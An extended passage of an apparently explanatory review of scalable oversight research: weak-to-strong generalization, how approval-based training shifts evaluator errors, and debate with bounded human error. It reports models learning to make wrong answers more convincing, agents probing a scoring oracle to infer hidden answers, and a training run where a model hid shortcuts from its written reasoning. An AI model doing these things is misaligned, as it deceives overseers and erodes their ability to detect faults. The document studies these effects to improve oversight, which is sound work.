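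With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the method raised the median gap recovered on the language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Smaller students did slightly worse with it than without it. The method depends on the student's own leanings being mostly right, because it reinforces a confident mistake as strongly as a confident correct answer. The rounding also assumed that half of the correct answers were "yes", which was true of these questions by design.

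### Same accuracy, different kinds of error

Two sets of labels can be equally accurate and still produce students of very different accuracy. Burns and colleagues first showed this with simple classifiers that answered science questions using features from a language model. The teacher saw only some of the features and the student saw all of them. The student could therefore reproduce any of the teacher's mistakes, and it did little better than the teacher. When the researchers replaced those mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they instead added random mistakes to the teacher's own, the student avoided the random ones and was about as accurate as the original teacher.

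In a second test, they made some of the true answers to the language questions wrong in different ways, keeping the error rate the same. One version had wrong labels on the longest questions, another on the shortest, and another on the questions that the strong model was most confident about. The gap recovered still varied widely. Students learned the errors on long questions much faster than they learned a real teacher's errors.

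The last test made copying as easy as possible by adding to each question a sentence that gave the teacher's answer. The average gap recovered fell to 0.002 with ordinary training and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 without the added sentence.

An error rate is therefore not enough to predict how well a student will do. If evaluators are wrong on 20% of cases, a student might correct most of those errors or almost none, depending on how easily it can learn their pattern.

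### Why a student can beat its teacher

Students also drop some systematic errors. Suppose a student scores two versions of the same answer, one of them neatly formatted. Both deserve 6 points. The teacher is biased toward neat formatting, so it gives the neat version 9 and the plain one 5. The student's internal representation ignores formatting, so it has to give both versions the same score. The closest it can get to the teacher's scores is their average, 7.

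The teacher's average squared error is (3² + 1²) / 2 = 5, and the student's is 1. The student couldn't represent a preference for formatting, so it dropped that part of the error. It still scores 1 point too high, as the teacher did on average, because it could represent that part.

The average squared difference between the student's scores and the teacher's is (2² + 2²) / 2 = 4, which is exactly how much the student improved. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call this difference the misfit. They proved that under certain conditions the student improves on its teacher by at least the misfit. If d(A, B) is the average squared difference between A and B, then

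d(student, truth) ≤ d(teacher, truth) − d(student, teacher)

The proof uses a version of Pythagoras' theorem. Each possible set of scores is a point in space. The student can reach only some of these points, and training takes it to the one nearest the teacher. If the student can also reach the truth, the lines from the trained student to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from the teacher to the truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them. In the example, the angle is exactly 90 degrees, so 5 = 4 + 1.

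The theorem needs three conditions:

- Errors are measured by their squares.
- Any blend of two rules the student could learn is also a rule it could learn. This holds when training adjusts only the last layer of a network.
- The student could represent the truth. If it can only come close, the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how close it comes.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to other measures of error, including the one most commonly used to train models that sort cases into categories.

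In experiments on simulated data and on the properties of molecules, Charikar and colleagues found that the improvement was almost exactly equal to the misfit. Anyone can measure the misfit without true answers, by comparing a student's answers with its teacher's. But when the researchers reversed the roles, so that a strong model taught a weak one, the misfit showed how much accuracy the student had lost. A disagreement of 4 points may therefore be an improvement or a deterioration, and developers can tell which only if they have some reason to believe that the student is capable of learning the truth.

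### Why the more accurate supervisor can be the worse teacher

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows why it can be a mistake for developers to pick the most accurate of several supervisors. In its example, two supervisors have squared errors of 8 and 2. The student can't represent the truth perfectly, so it would have an error of 2 even with true labels. In one situation, the student can represent only the second supervisor's errors, and in the other, only the first's.

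| Supervisor | Supervisor's error | Student's error if it drops the large errors and keeps the small ones | Student's error if it keeps the large errors and drops the small ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| More accurate | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 3 | 6 |

The supervisors' average error is 5 in both situations, but the students' average error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. If the student drops the large errors, the less accurate supervisor is the better teacher. In simulations by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no particular pattern and 0.34 when they did.

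Comparing the supervisors doesn't solve the problem, because it can't detect an error they share. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the cases, the labels and the trained students are identical, and only the hidden true answers differ. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels has an error 1 point higher than that supervisor's in one situation and 3 points lower in the other. For the second supervisor, these results are swapped. Developers without true answers therefore can't reliably tell which supervisor would help, however many labels they collect.

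A few true answers can settle the choice, because very little information is missing. To find the best way to combine m supervisors, developers need to estimate at most m − 1 unknown numbers, however large the student is. With n true answers, the expected extra error from choosing imperfect weights is at most

v² × (m − 1) / n

where v is the largest size a true answer can have. With five supervisors, 200 true answers and scores between −2 and 2, the limit is 4 × 4 / 200 = 0.08, which is tiny compared with the difference between 3 and 6. Deciding whether each supervisor's labels would help at all can take more. In the simulations, it took between about 100 and 750 true answers to get all of these decisions right 90% of the time, depending on the number of supervisors and how much they had in common.

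These results cover only squared error and students that learn in a simple, linear way, and all the experiments used simulated data. The cases with true answers also have to come from the same mix as the cases the student will face. Li and Cai point out that a random sample may miss rare kinds of case, and a sample of checkable cases contains no uncheckable ones. Developers could use this method to choose among panels of evaluators for moderately hard cases, but they would have to assume that the same choice was right for uncheckable ones.

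### When the student does worse than its teacher

Most of the early experiments gave the teacher and the student the same kinds of cases. Evaluators of advanced AI systems will probably face cases unlike those they learned from, and several studies from 2025 found that this mismatch can weaken or reverse the effect.

One reason a model makes errors is that it relies on a misleading cue. Photographs of cows usually show pastures and photographs of camels usually show deserts, so a classifier may learn to recognize the background and then mislabel a camel in a pasture. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyzed a student model trained on the labels of such a classifier, its teacher. In their mathematical model, the student always beats its teacher if it has enough labels and the share of unusual cases, such as camels in pastures,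 is the same in both sets of training data. If the shares differ, the student can fail to beat its teacher however many labels it gets. This can happen when unusual cases make up 40% of the teacher's data and 10% of the student's, provided that usual and unusual cases are different enough.

Experiments on four sets of images followed the same pattern. When the teacher had learned from unbalanced data, giving the student more balanced data reduced its advantage. Developers who assume that a more balanced set of cases is safer could therefore be wrong. Retraining the student on the cases where it was most confident, using a method that tolerates wrong labels, partly remedied the problem. It improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

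The student can also fail when the cases are unfamiliar to the teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs degraded in 19 ways. For 11 of the 19, the student was less accurate than its teacher. The researchers compare the teacher to a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine.

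Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several teachers and learns how much weight to give each one. The student starts with the cases on which all the teachers agree, then adjusts the weights as it trains on the rest. RAVEN usually ended up giving the most weight to the most accurate teacher, without seeing any true answers. On unfamiliar cases, it beat the best alternative method by 33% to 57%, depending on the task. But the method relies on the teachers being mostly right when they agree. If all the teachers share an error, the student learns it in the first stage, and no choice of weights can remove it.

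*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) studies how well a student's own knowledge can correct its teacher when that knowledge is also biased. Suppose the right score is 10, the student's earlier training leads it to give 12, and the teacher gives 14. Any mixture of the two lies between 12 and 14, so it is still too high. If the student's training had led it to give 7 instead, some mixture would equal exactly 10, but developers would need to know the right score to find that mixture.

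Somerstep and colleagues proved that, in their model, more data doesn't remove this error. The error also remains if developers show the student some of the teacher's labels and ask it to write better ones, because the student has to infer from biased examples what developers want. An idealized procedure could recover the right answers from the same two sources of data, but it requires detailed knowledge of how both are biased and is impractical for real tasks. In an experiment with school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from training on weaker models' answers.

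### AI agents search for a better method

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported much better results from a search by AI agents. Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task similar to OpenAI's chatbot task, using a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The best method recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing their code and findings, and recovered 0.97. Their work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

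The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, which they had not used to develop it. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on programming, where the student's first guesses were much less accurate.

One of the agents' methods is an error model that estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each case, using features such as how confident the teacher is, which answer the student prefers, and whether that preference changes when the question is reworded. It then combines the teacher's label with the student's preference to get a probability for each answer, trains the student on those probabilities, and repeats the process. This resembles the Dawid-Skene method, except that the teacher's error rate can vary from case to case. The agents' method recovered 0.78 of the gap.

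This method had recovered most of the gap between two small models. Wen and colleagues then tried it where developers would want to use it, on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, with real data on which answers people found more helpful. The score rose by 0.5 points, which could easily have been chance. The model's own preferences between the answers were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they asked for those preferences in too simple a way, for instance by not letting the model reason first.

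The agents also had help that no one could give them on uncheckable cases. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each time they received a score based on the true answers, which they never saw directly. Some exploited this by changing one prediction at a time and using the change in score to work out the true answer. Others trained many copies of a model and kept the one that happened to score best. On programming problems, some ignored the teacher and ran the code to see whether it worked.

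The best method transferred to mathematics and programming, which suggests that it doesn't depend entirely on such tricks. But the agents still used the scores to guide their search, much as a few true answers guide the choice of supervisors in Li and Cai's theory. Without the scores, the agents could have invented the same methods but would have had no basis for choosing which to keep.

### Would human errors be easier to learn?

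The teachers in these experiments were small models trained on true answers, and they made mistakes mainly because they weren't capable enough. People also make mistakes because they are in a hurry, trust a confident tone or never learned the relevant rule. Kordi and colleagues found little connection between what is hard for people and what is hard for models, so even a person and a small model with the same error rate would probably make mistakes on different cases.

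Burns and colleagues list two ways this could make their results too optimistic. The first is that a strong model may be much better at imitating people than at imitating small models. It was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including people's mistakes and their reasons for them, but it has had little training in predicting what a small model would get wrong. In their experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. With human teachers the trend could reverse, because larger models may be better at predicting people's mistakes.

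The second is that the students had probably seen people do similar tasks well. Simple science questions and their answers, for example, appear all over the internet. A model might find it harder to apply knowledge that no person has ever written down. Burns and colleagues tested this with an image model that had learned from pictures without any labels. Its teacher, an image classifier from 2012, was right 56.6% of the time. The student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when it trained on true labels. So a student can beat its teacher without having seen examples of the task, but this test doesn't show how easily it would learn human mistakes.

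Language models have had mixed success at predicting human mistakes, but most of those tests gave them no examples from the task. A student trained on human verdicts sees thousands of examples, and it may need only a few to learn that evaluators approve answers with long lists of references. In the closest comparison, students quickly learned the errors on long questions, which follow an equally simple rule.

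A strong model would therefore probably find people's systematic errors easier to learn than a small model's, and their careless slips about as hard to learn as random noise. If so, training on human verdicts would remove many of the errors that averaging already removes and keep many of those that it doesn't. Human writing also includes corrections of common mistakes, so a strong model may know both what people tend to say and what is true, which is a reason for more optimism. But if the labels contain the mistakes, a model that predicts what people say (the human simulator) fits them better than one that reports what is true. A student trained on a small model's labels doesn't already know how to imitate its teacher in this way.

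Researchers could test this on moderately hard cases, where they know the true answers. They would train three copies of a student model, each on labels that are 70% accurate. The first copy would learn from people's quick verdicts, the second from a small model's answers, and the third from true answers with random mistakes added. If the copies reached 72%, 80% and 86% accuracy, respectively, the first would have learned most of the human errors, and experiments that use small models in place of people would be too optimistic. If the first two copies both reached 80%, a small model would be a reasonable stand-in for a person on that task. Burns and colleagues suggest starting cheaply by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise a strong model.

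The kinds of human error in the test matter as much as the number. Many of the errors should come from missing knowledge, because errors made in haste would probably behave like random mistakes and make the student look good at correcting people.

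## How training for human approval changes the errors

An error rate describes how evaluators judged one set of outputs. If developers use those judgments as a reward in training, the next set will contain more outputs like the approved ones, including ones with flaws the evaluators missed. An error model fitted to the first set can then fail on the second, even if the evaluators and questions stay the same.

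### Selection for approval

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 outputs, of which 20% are flawed. Evaluators approve 95% of the good outputs and 10% of the flawed ones. Developers then train the system to win the evaluators' approval. It still produces flawed outputs 20% of the time, but the flawed outputs are now more convincing, and evaluators approve 60% of them.

| | Before training | After training |
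|---|---|---|
| Good outputs approved | 760 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
| Flawed outputs approved | 20 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| All outputs approved | 780 | 880 |
| Flawed share of approved outputs | 2.6% | 13.6% |

Approval rose from 78% to 88%, but the system is right only as often as before, and approved outputs are now five times as likely to be flawed. Someone who saw only the approval rate would think the system had improved.

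Training can raise the share of flawed outputs that evaluators approve even if the evaluators stay just as careful. Suppose the 200 flawed outputs are answers to questions that the system can't get right. At first, 180 have an obvious flaw, which evaluators always catch, and 20 have a hidden flaw, which they always miss. On these questions, the system earns approval only when the flaw is hidden, so training makes hidden flaws more common, until 120 outputs have a hidden flaw and 80 have an obvious one. Evaluators still catch every obvious flaw and miss every hidden one, but they now approve 60% of the flawed outputs, up from 10%.

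Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this kind of selection with the Price equation, which biologists use to work out how a trait's average level changes from one generation to the next. For a trait that anyone can measure from the output itself, the equation is

change in average level = covariance of ω and s

Here s is the amount of the trait in an output, and ω is the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to become more likely. In the example, 10% of the answers to the questions the system can't get right start with hidden flaws. If one step multiplies the probability of these answers by 1.9 and that of the other answers by 0.9, the covariance is 0.1 × 1.9 − 0.1 = 0.09, and the share with hidden flaws rises to 19%.

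Training can spread a trait that the reward doesn't measure, so even a perfectly accurate reward can change how a system goes wrong. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. But when the suggestions were right at least half the time, following them often earned the reward, and after 100 training steps the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. In a simpler simulation, a trait that no output had at the start could not spread, so a new kind of flaw has to appear at least once before training can favour it.

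### An experiment on people and a failed replication

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known test of this effect on real evaluators. In their reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program, and could run it and write their own tests.

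The reading task used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Arena. The programming reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
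|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely rose. The last two columns include only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions can't explain the increase. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness can't explain it either. The trained models invented more believable evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

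Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute what caused these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code for the reading task cut the stories so short during training that about 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The reward models didn't see the stories at all. A model trained this way can only learn to be persuasive, because it has hardly any way to learn which answers are correct.

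They then reran the reading experiment with general preferences. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer base model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. Cutting the stories explains why the model learned so little, but it doesn't fully reproduce the original result.

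The original researchers replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check everything either. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions this choice. Their own evidence is also incomplete, because they reran only one of the three experiments, without human evaluators. The programming task had a milder version of the flaw, with about 30% of the problem descriptions cut short. They accept that training for approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, but think the reported effects are probably much too large.

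The human results still show that training can make wrong outputs far more convincing to the same kind of evaluator, but they are weak evidence about how often ordinary training does this. The effect probably depends on whether the reward can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When the reward was based on the full story, it could, and the model did best by answering correctly. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead of approval, accuracy also improved, and wrong outputs misled people far less often. When no one can check the answer, evaluators are more like the reward models that never saw the story, so the disputed experiment may be a better guide to such cases than to ordinary ones. The comparison isn't exact, because an advanced AI system might know the right answer, while a model with a shortened story couldn't.

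### Evaluators who expect the system to be right

The errors can also change because the evaluators do. As a system improves, people come to trust it, and may stop noticing flaws they would have caught in less reliable work. Suppose training reduces flawed outputs from 20% to 5%, but evaluators now approve 60% of them instead of 10%. The flawed share of approved outputs becomes

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 3.2%

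That is more than the original 2.6%, although the system makes a quarter as many mistakes.

Recchia and colleagues studied how people judge a system they know is usually right. Their reanalysis of the experiment by Bowman and colleagues had suggested that people may have answered the factual questions they knew and otherwise deferred to the assistant. On the factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none. People probably talk longer about questions they find hard, so this doesn't prove that the conversations made them less accurate.

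In a new experiment, 192 people answered questions too hard for most of them, with help from GPT-3.5. People who chatted with the model were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. A second group also read AI-written arguments for both answers and scored 73%, which was not clearly different from the model's score.

The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 participants answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received six AI-written questions to guide their research. Participants were right 73% of the time with this guidance and 74% without it. Someone who always accepted GPT-4's answer would have scored 75%.

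Participants' written explanations help show why their research did so little. Many took finding no contradiction as confirmation, and one wrote that the AI's answer must be correct because nothing had disputed it. But if only an expert can recognise a flaw, a layperson will probably find no contradiction in 20 minutes, whether the answer is right or wrong. The research still had some value, because although it made participants more confident even in wrong answers, it raised their confidence in right answers more.

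Overall accuracy is a poor measure of evaluators. If a system's accuracy rises from 75% to 95%, so does the accuracy of an evaluator who accepts every output and catches no mistakes. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators approve is more informative. Recchia and colleagues caution that expert judges or better-designed help might do better, since their participants were not experts and the forms of help were simple.

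### Errors in AI-written research

Developers may soon depend on evaluators to review AI agents' research on the safety of later AI systems. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this research could pass careful review and still be badly wrong, even if the agents never try to deceive anyone.

The goal of such research is to estimate how likely the next system is to be secretly pursuing its own aims. Researchers have to judge this from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and their judgements are often flawed. If developers train agents on those judgements, the remaining errors will mostly be ones that reviewers don't notice. In many sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but here developers might release a dangerous system first.

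Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested. The mistake is easy to fix, but a reviewer who has only checked human work might never think to look at file names. An error model fitted to human mistakes would also miss it, because it has no examples of that kind. In other cases, an agent might rely on concepts that people can't follow, and reviewers would have no way to find the error.

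Even if each study is sound, reviewers may combine them badly. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a system is safe, and each would have a 50% chance of giving that result if the system were dangerous. If the studies were independent, a dangerous system would pass all ten about one time in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰). But suppose the studies share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and a dangerous system would pass every study if it were false. A dangerous system would then pass all ten about 10% of the time. Agents with the same weights and training are likely to share assumptions, and they can write far more studies than people have time to compare.

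Bowkis and colleagues concede that people can still catch many of the agents' errors fairly easily, and that human research contains hidden errors too. They support their argument with examples of AI systems overselling their work and cheating on tests, but they haven't measured whether the errors that survive review are harder to find in AI research than in human research. Researchers could test this by putting both kinds of paper through the same review, then having another team search much more thoroughly for errors in the papers that passed.

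### Whether critics and audits can keep pace

One reply is that reviewers will improve along with the systems they review, because they can use AI critics to look for flaws. Some evidence supports this. In the experiment mentioned earlier, AI-written critiques helped evaluators find about 50% more flaws in summaries. Axiom's agents also exposed mistakes in a famous mathematical proof, which had gone unrepaired for decades. A computer checked every step in that project, so a criticism that only sounded right would have failed the check.

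Critics have done less well where no computer could check them. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, experts reviewed the AI-written research questions for the 12 cases that GPT-4 had answered incorrectly, and judged only 39% of the questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. Current models would probably write better questions, but they also write more convincing answers. If developers train critics for human approval, the critics may learn to make persuasive objections, whether correct or not.

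Automatic detectors may have a similar weakness. One probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own trained model, it did little better than guessing. A detector that finds planted flaws may therefore miss flaws that arise during training.

A second reply is that developers can keep auditing fresh samples of outputs. The samples don't need to grow with the number of outputs, since a random sample of 400 estimates the error rate almost as precisely for a million outputs as for 10,000. Auditors can therefore measure how often reviewers are wrong even when there are too many outputs for anyone to catch every mistake.

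The critique by Chandna and colleagues was a successful audit. They reran a well-known, peer-reviewed experiment and found problems that its reviewers had apparently missed. But the audit was slow and expensive. Each run needed about eight high-end chips for three days, the team could do only one run at a time, and the critique appeared more than a year after the original paper. An AI system could go through many rounds of training in that time.

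An audit also needs to give people something the original evaluators lacked, such as the whole story or the full set of tests. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs can be fooled like other evaluators. Critics and audits are therefore most likely to keep working when someone can run the program or repeat the experiment. They help much less in judging how relevant an experiment is to a future system. Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to keep disagreeing about that even after breaking the question into smaller ones.

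### Shortcuts that disappeared from the written reasoning

An example from Google shows how a fault can become harder to see while it becomes more common. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. The run didn't contribute to any released model.

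Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. But features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more frequent, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

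If those features track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who only counted words in the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a similar run without the penalty on written reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, although it compares only two runs. The training used a penalty on written reasoning instead of approval from human evaluators, but the selection works the same way, because the model could avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them.

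### Signs of a shift and when to re-measure

Developers can look for several signs that training has changed the errors:

- Approval rises, but accuracy in careful audits does not.
- Evaluators approve a larger share of the outputs that audits find to be wrong, or become more confident about them.
- Outputs pass the checks that evaluators usually make but fail more thorough ones, as with the programs that passed only simple tests.
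- Auditors find kinds of flaw that were rare or absent in earlier rounds.
- The system mentions a fault less often, but the fault is still as common in its work.

None of these is proof by itself. For instance, approval can rise faster than accuracy because answers have become clearer or more polite, which is a real improvement if evaluators are judging more than correctness.

Developers can find out whether the outputs or the evaluators have changed by keeping a fixed set of old outputs with known flaws and mixing some into each round of evaluation. Suppose evaluators used to catch 90% of the flaws in both old and new outputs. If they still catch 90% of the old flaws but only 40% of the new ones, the new flaws are harder to see. If they catch only 40% of both, the evaluators have probably become less careful or more trusting. The set must be large enough that no evaluator sees the same output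 twice.

Large shifts are easy to detect. In the example at the start of this section, an audit of 400 outputs would find about 80 flawed ones, and evaluators would have approved about 8 of those before training and 48 after it. If the approval rate for flawed outputs rose only from 10% to 20%, evaluators would approve just 8 more, which could be chance. To detect that reliably, developers would need about 200 flawed outputs in each round, which means auditing about 1,000 outputs per round.

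Soubki and colleagues recommend monitoring traits that the reward doesn't target throughout training, not just at the end. Full audits take too many resources to repeat after every step, but developers can easily track the approval rate and use it to decide when to audit. If 20% of outputs are flawed and evaluators keep approving good outputs at the same rate, each one-point rise in overall approval could reflect a five-point rise in the share of flawed outputs they approve. A rise in overall approval from 78% to 80% could then mean that evaluators approve 20% of flawed outputs instead of 10%, which would nearly double the flawed share of approved outputs, from 2.6% to 5%.

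In this example, a two-point rise since the last audit would be a sensible reason to run another. Developers should also audit before they release a new version or use its outputs to collect more training labels, and whenever they change the reward, the evaluators or the AI tools that help the evaluators. They also need some audits at fixed intervals, because approval can stay level when evaluators approve more flawed outputs but reject more good ones.

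Developers have to keep the audited verdicts out of training. If they reward the system for passing audits, training will start to favour flaws that the auditors miss, and later audits will underestimate the error rate. Developers who want to train on some careful verdicts can reserve a second group of auditors for measurement only, preferably with different methods.

Audits can update the estimated error rate only for cases that someone can check. If evaluators start approving twice as many flawed outputs on moderately hard cases, developers should stop relying on any earlier estimate for uncheckable ones. That estimate may be out of date even if the error rate on checkable cases stays the same, because training can favour hidden flaws on uncheckable cases without changing the system's performance on the rest.

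## Designing evaluation around a limit on the error rate

An error model has to predict which verdicts are wrong, and training can make its predictions out of date without anyone noticing. Developers could instead assume only that wrong verdicts are rare, and design an evaluation procedure that reaches the right conclusion whichever ones are wrong. Similarly, airlines fly planes that can stay in the air if any one engine fails, so no one has to predict which engine will fail.

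### Debate

The best-developed procedures of this kind use debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems take opposite sides on a question too hard for a person to judge, and narrow their disagreement to a point a person can check. Developers reward the winner, hoping that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One system defends the change, and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. They trace the function step by step until they disagree only about which version of a software library the company uses, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

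A human judge's answer to one small question can settle a whole debate, so a mistake in that answer can do a lot of damage. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), an outline of how developers might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, lists good human input as one of the argument's conditions. Asking several people wouldn't help if a debater had learned to end debates on questions that nearly everyone gets wrong.

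### Assuming that errors are rare

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving, who then worked at the UK AI Security Institute, proposed a way to tolerate such mistakes. He starts with an evaluation too long for anyone to carry out in full, in which a hard question is repeatedly broken into smaller ones and a person answers the smallest. He doesn't model how the person reaches her answers. Debate is a shortcut through this evaluation, so if her mistakes would spoil the full version, they can spoil the debate too.

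He then assumes that she is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions:

P(her answer to a random question is wrong) ≤ ε

This assumption is about errors on questions that developers don't know people misjudge. If developers know that people misjudge a certain kind of question, they can deal with it separately, for instance by not asking it.

Finally, he adds a rule to the debate. Alice, one of the AI systems, argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may replace the person's answers to any set of questions with answers he likes, as long as the set makes up no more than a fraction ε of all questions. Bob will choose the set that hurts Alice most, so if she still wins, her argument should also survive the person's real mistakes, wherever they are. Irving concludes that if both debaters had unlimited computing power, Alice could win only when some argument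 for her statement is robust to errors on a fraction ε of questions.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite 10 answers. If Alice's argument has 20 steps that must all be right, he overwrites one and wins. But in an example adapted from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice claims that most of the 99 studies on a subject support her conclusion, and 66 of them do. Bob would have to overwrite 17 answers to bring the number down to 49, but he can overwrite only 10, so he loses. If only 50 studies supported her, overwriting one answer would be enough.

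The rule therefore makes Alice lose some debates in which she is right, including any that depend on a long chain of reasoning. The protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues also rejects delicate arguments, and they suggest handling mathematical claims separately by requiring proofs that a computer can check.

Bob's set may be far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate begins, and asking the copy whether to overwrite the answer to each question that comes up. Developers would reset the copy every time to keep it consistent, and test it on random questions to check that it doesn't overwrite too many. The copy would have to anticipate much of the debate, though, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid that.

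### Ordinary and steered questions

An error rate of 1% means little until someone specifies which questions it covers. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they ordinarily face but most of the questions that come up in debates.

Suppose people get 1% of ordinary questions wrong, and a debate depends on 20 such questions, chosen independently. The chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Now suppose the debaters steer the debate so that each question has a 50% chance of coming from the 1% that people get wrong. All 20 answers will then be right in fewer than one in a million debates, even though people still get only 1% of ordinary questions wrong.

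An argument that needs only a majority of the answers to be right almost never fails with ordinary questions. With steered questions, there is a 41% chance that at least 11 of the 20 answers are wrong. The debaters don't have to plan the steering, because training favours whatever questions help them win.

Developers could reduce the damage by limiting how far debaters can steer the questions. If no question is more than k times as common in debates as in ordinary use, an error rate of ε in ordinary use can rise to at most k × ε in debates. With k = 5, an error rate of 1% can rise to at most 5%, which still gives a 64% chance of at least one wrong answer in 20. Steering half of the questions into the faulty 1% requires a k of at least 50.

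To apply such a limit, developers need to know how common each question is in both settings. Irving points out that they can always find out which questions trained debaters ask, but may not know which ones people ordinarily face. Instead of comparing the two settings, developers could estimate the error rate directly on the debaters' questions. They would have to repeat the estimate whenever further training changed those questions, and it could include only questions whose answers someone can check.

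### Wei Dai's objections

In a comment on the proposal, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but for many important questions, there are no true answers to compare with people's answers.

Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on larger teams with more expertise and time. If they also know which questions to sample (he concedes this is hard), they can learn something about ε.

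This brings back the extrapolation the proposal seemed to avoid. Larger teams can reveal mistakes only on the questions they can settle, and people's answers to the rest could all be wrong. Unless developers assume something about those answers, they can't justify an ε smaller than the share of questions the teams left unsettled.

Irving's other suggestion was to choose the largest ε that still permits progress. A larger ε lets Bob overwrite more answers, so fewer of Alice's arguments succeed. Developers would raise ε until the system stopped producing useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving admits that this isn't a great option, though he expects developers to need it for many safety settings. The resulting ε may be too low to protect them. If useful work stops when ε reaches 3% but people are wrong on 5% of questions, developers will set ε below the actual error rate, and they won't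 learn this from the procedure.

Dai also objected that a tiny fraction of all answers may be enough to decide any particular debate. He imagined replacing the person with a perfect source of answers about whether computer programs ever stop running. If the debate is about one program, Bob can overwrite every answer relevant to it, because those are a tiny fraction of the answers about all possible programs. Alice can then win only if she can prove her claim without the source.

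The example of the 99 studies has the same weakness. Alice won because there were only 1,000 questions. With a million questions, Bob could overwrite 10,000 answers, including all 99 about the studies.

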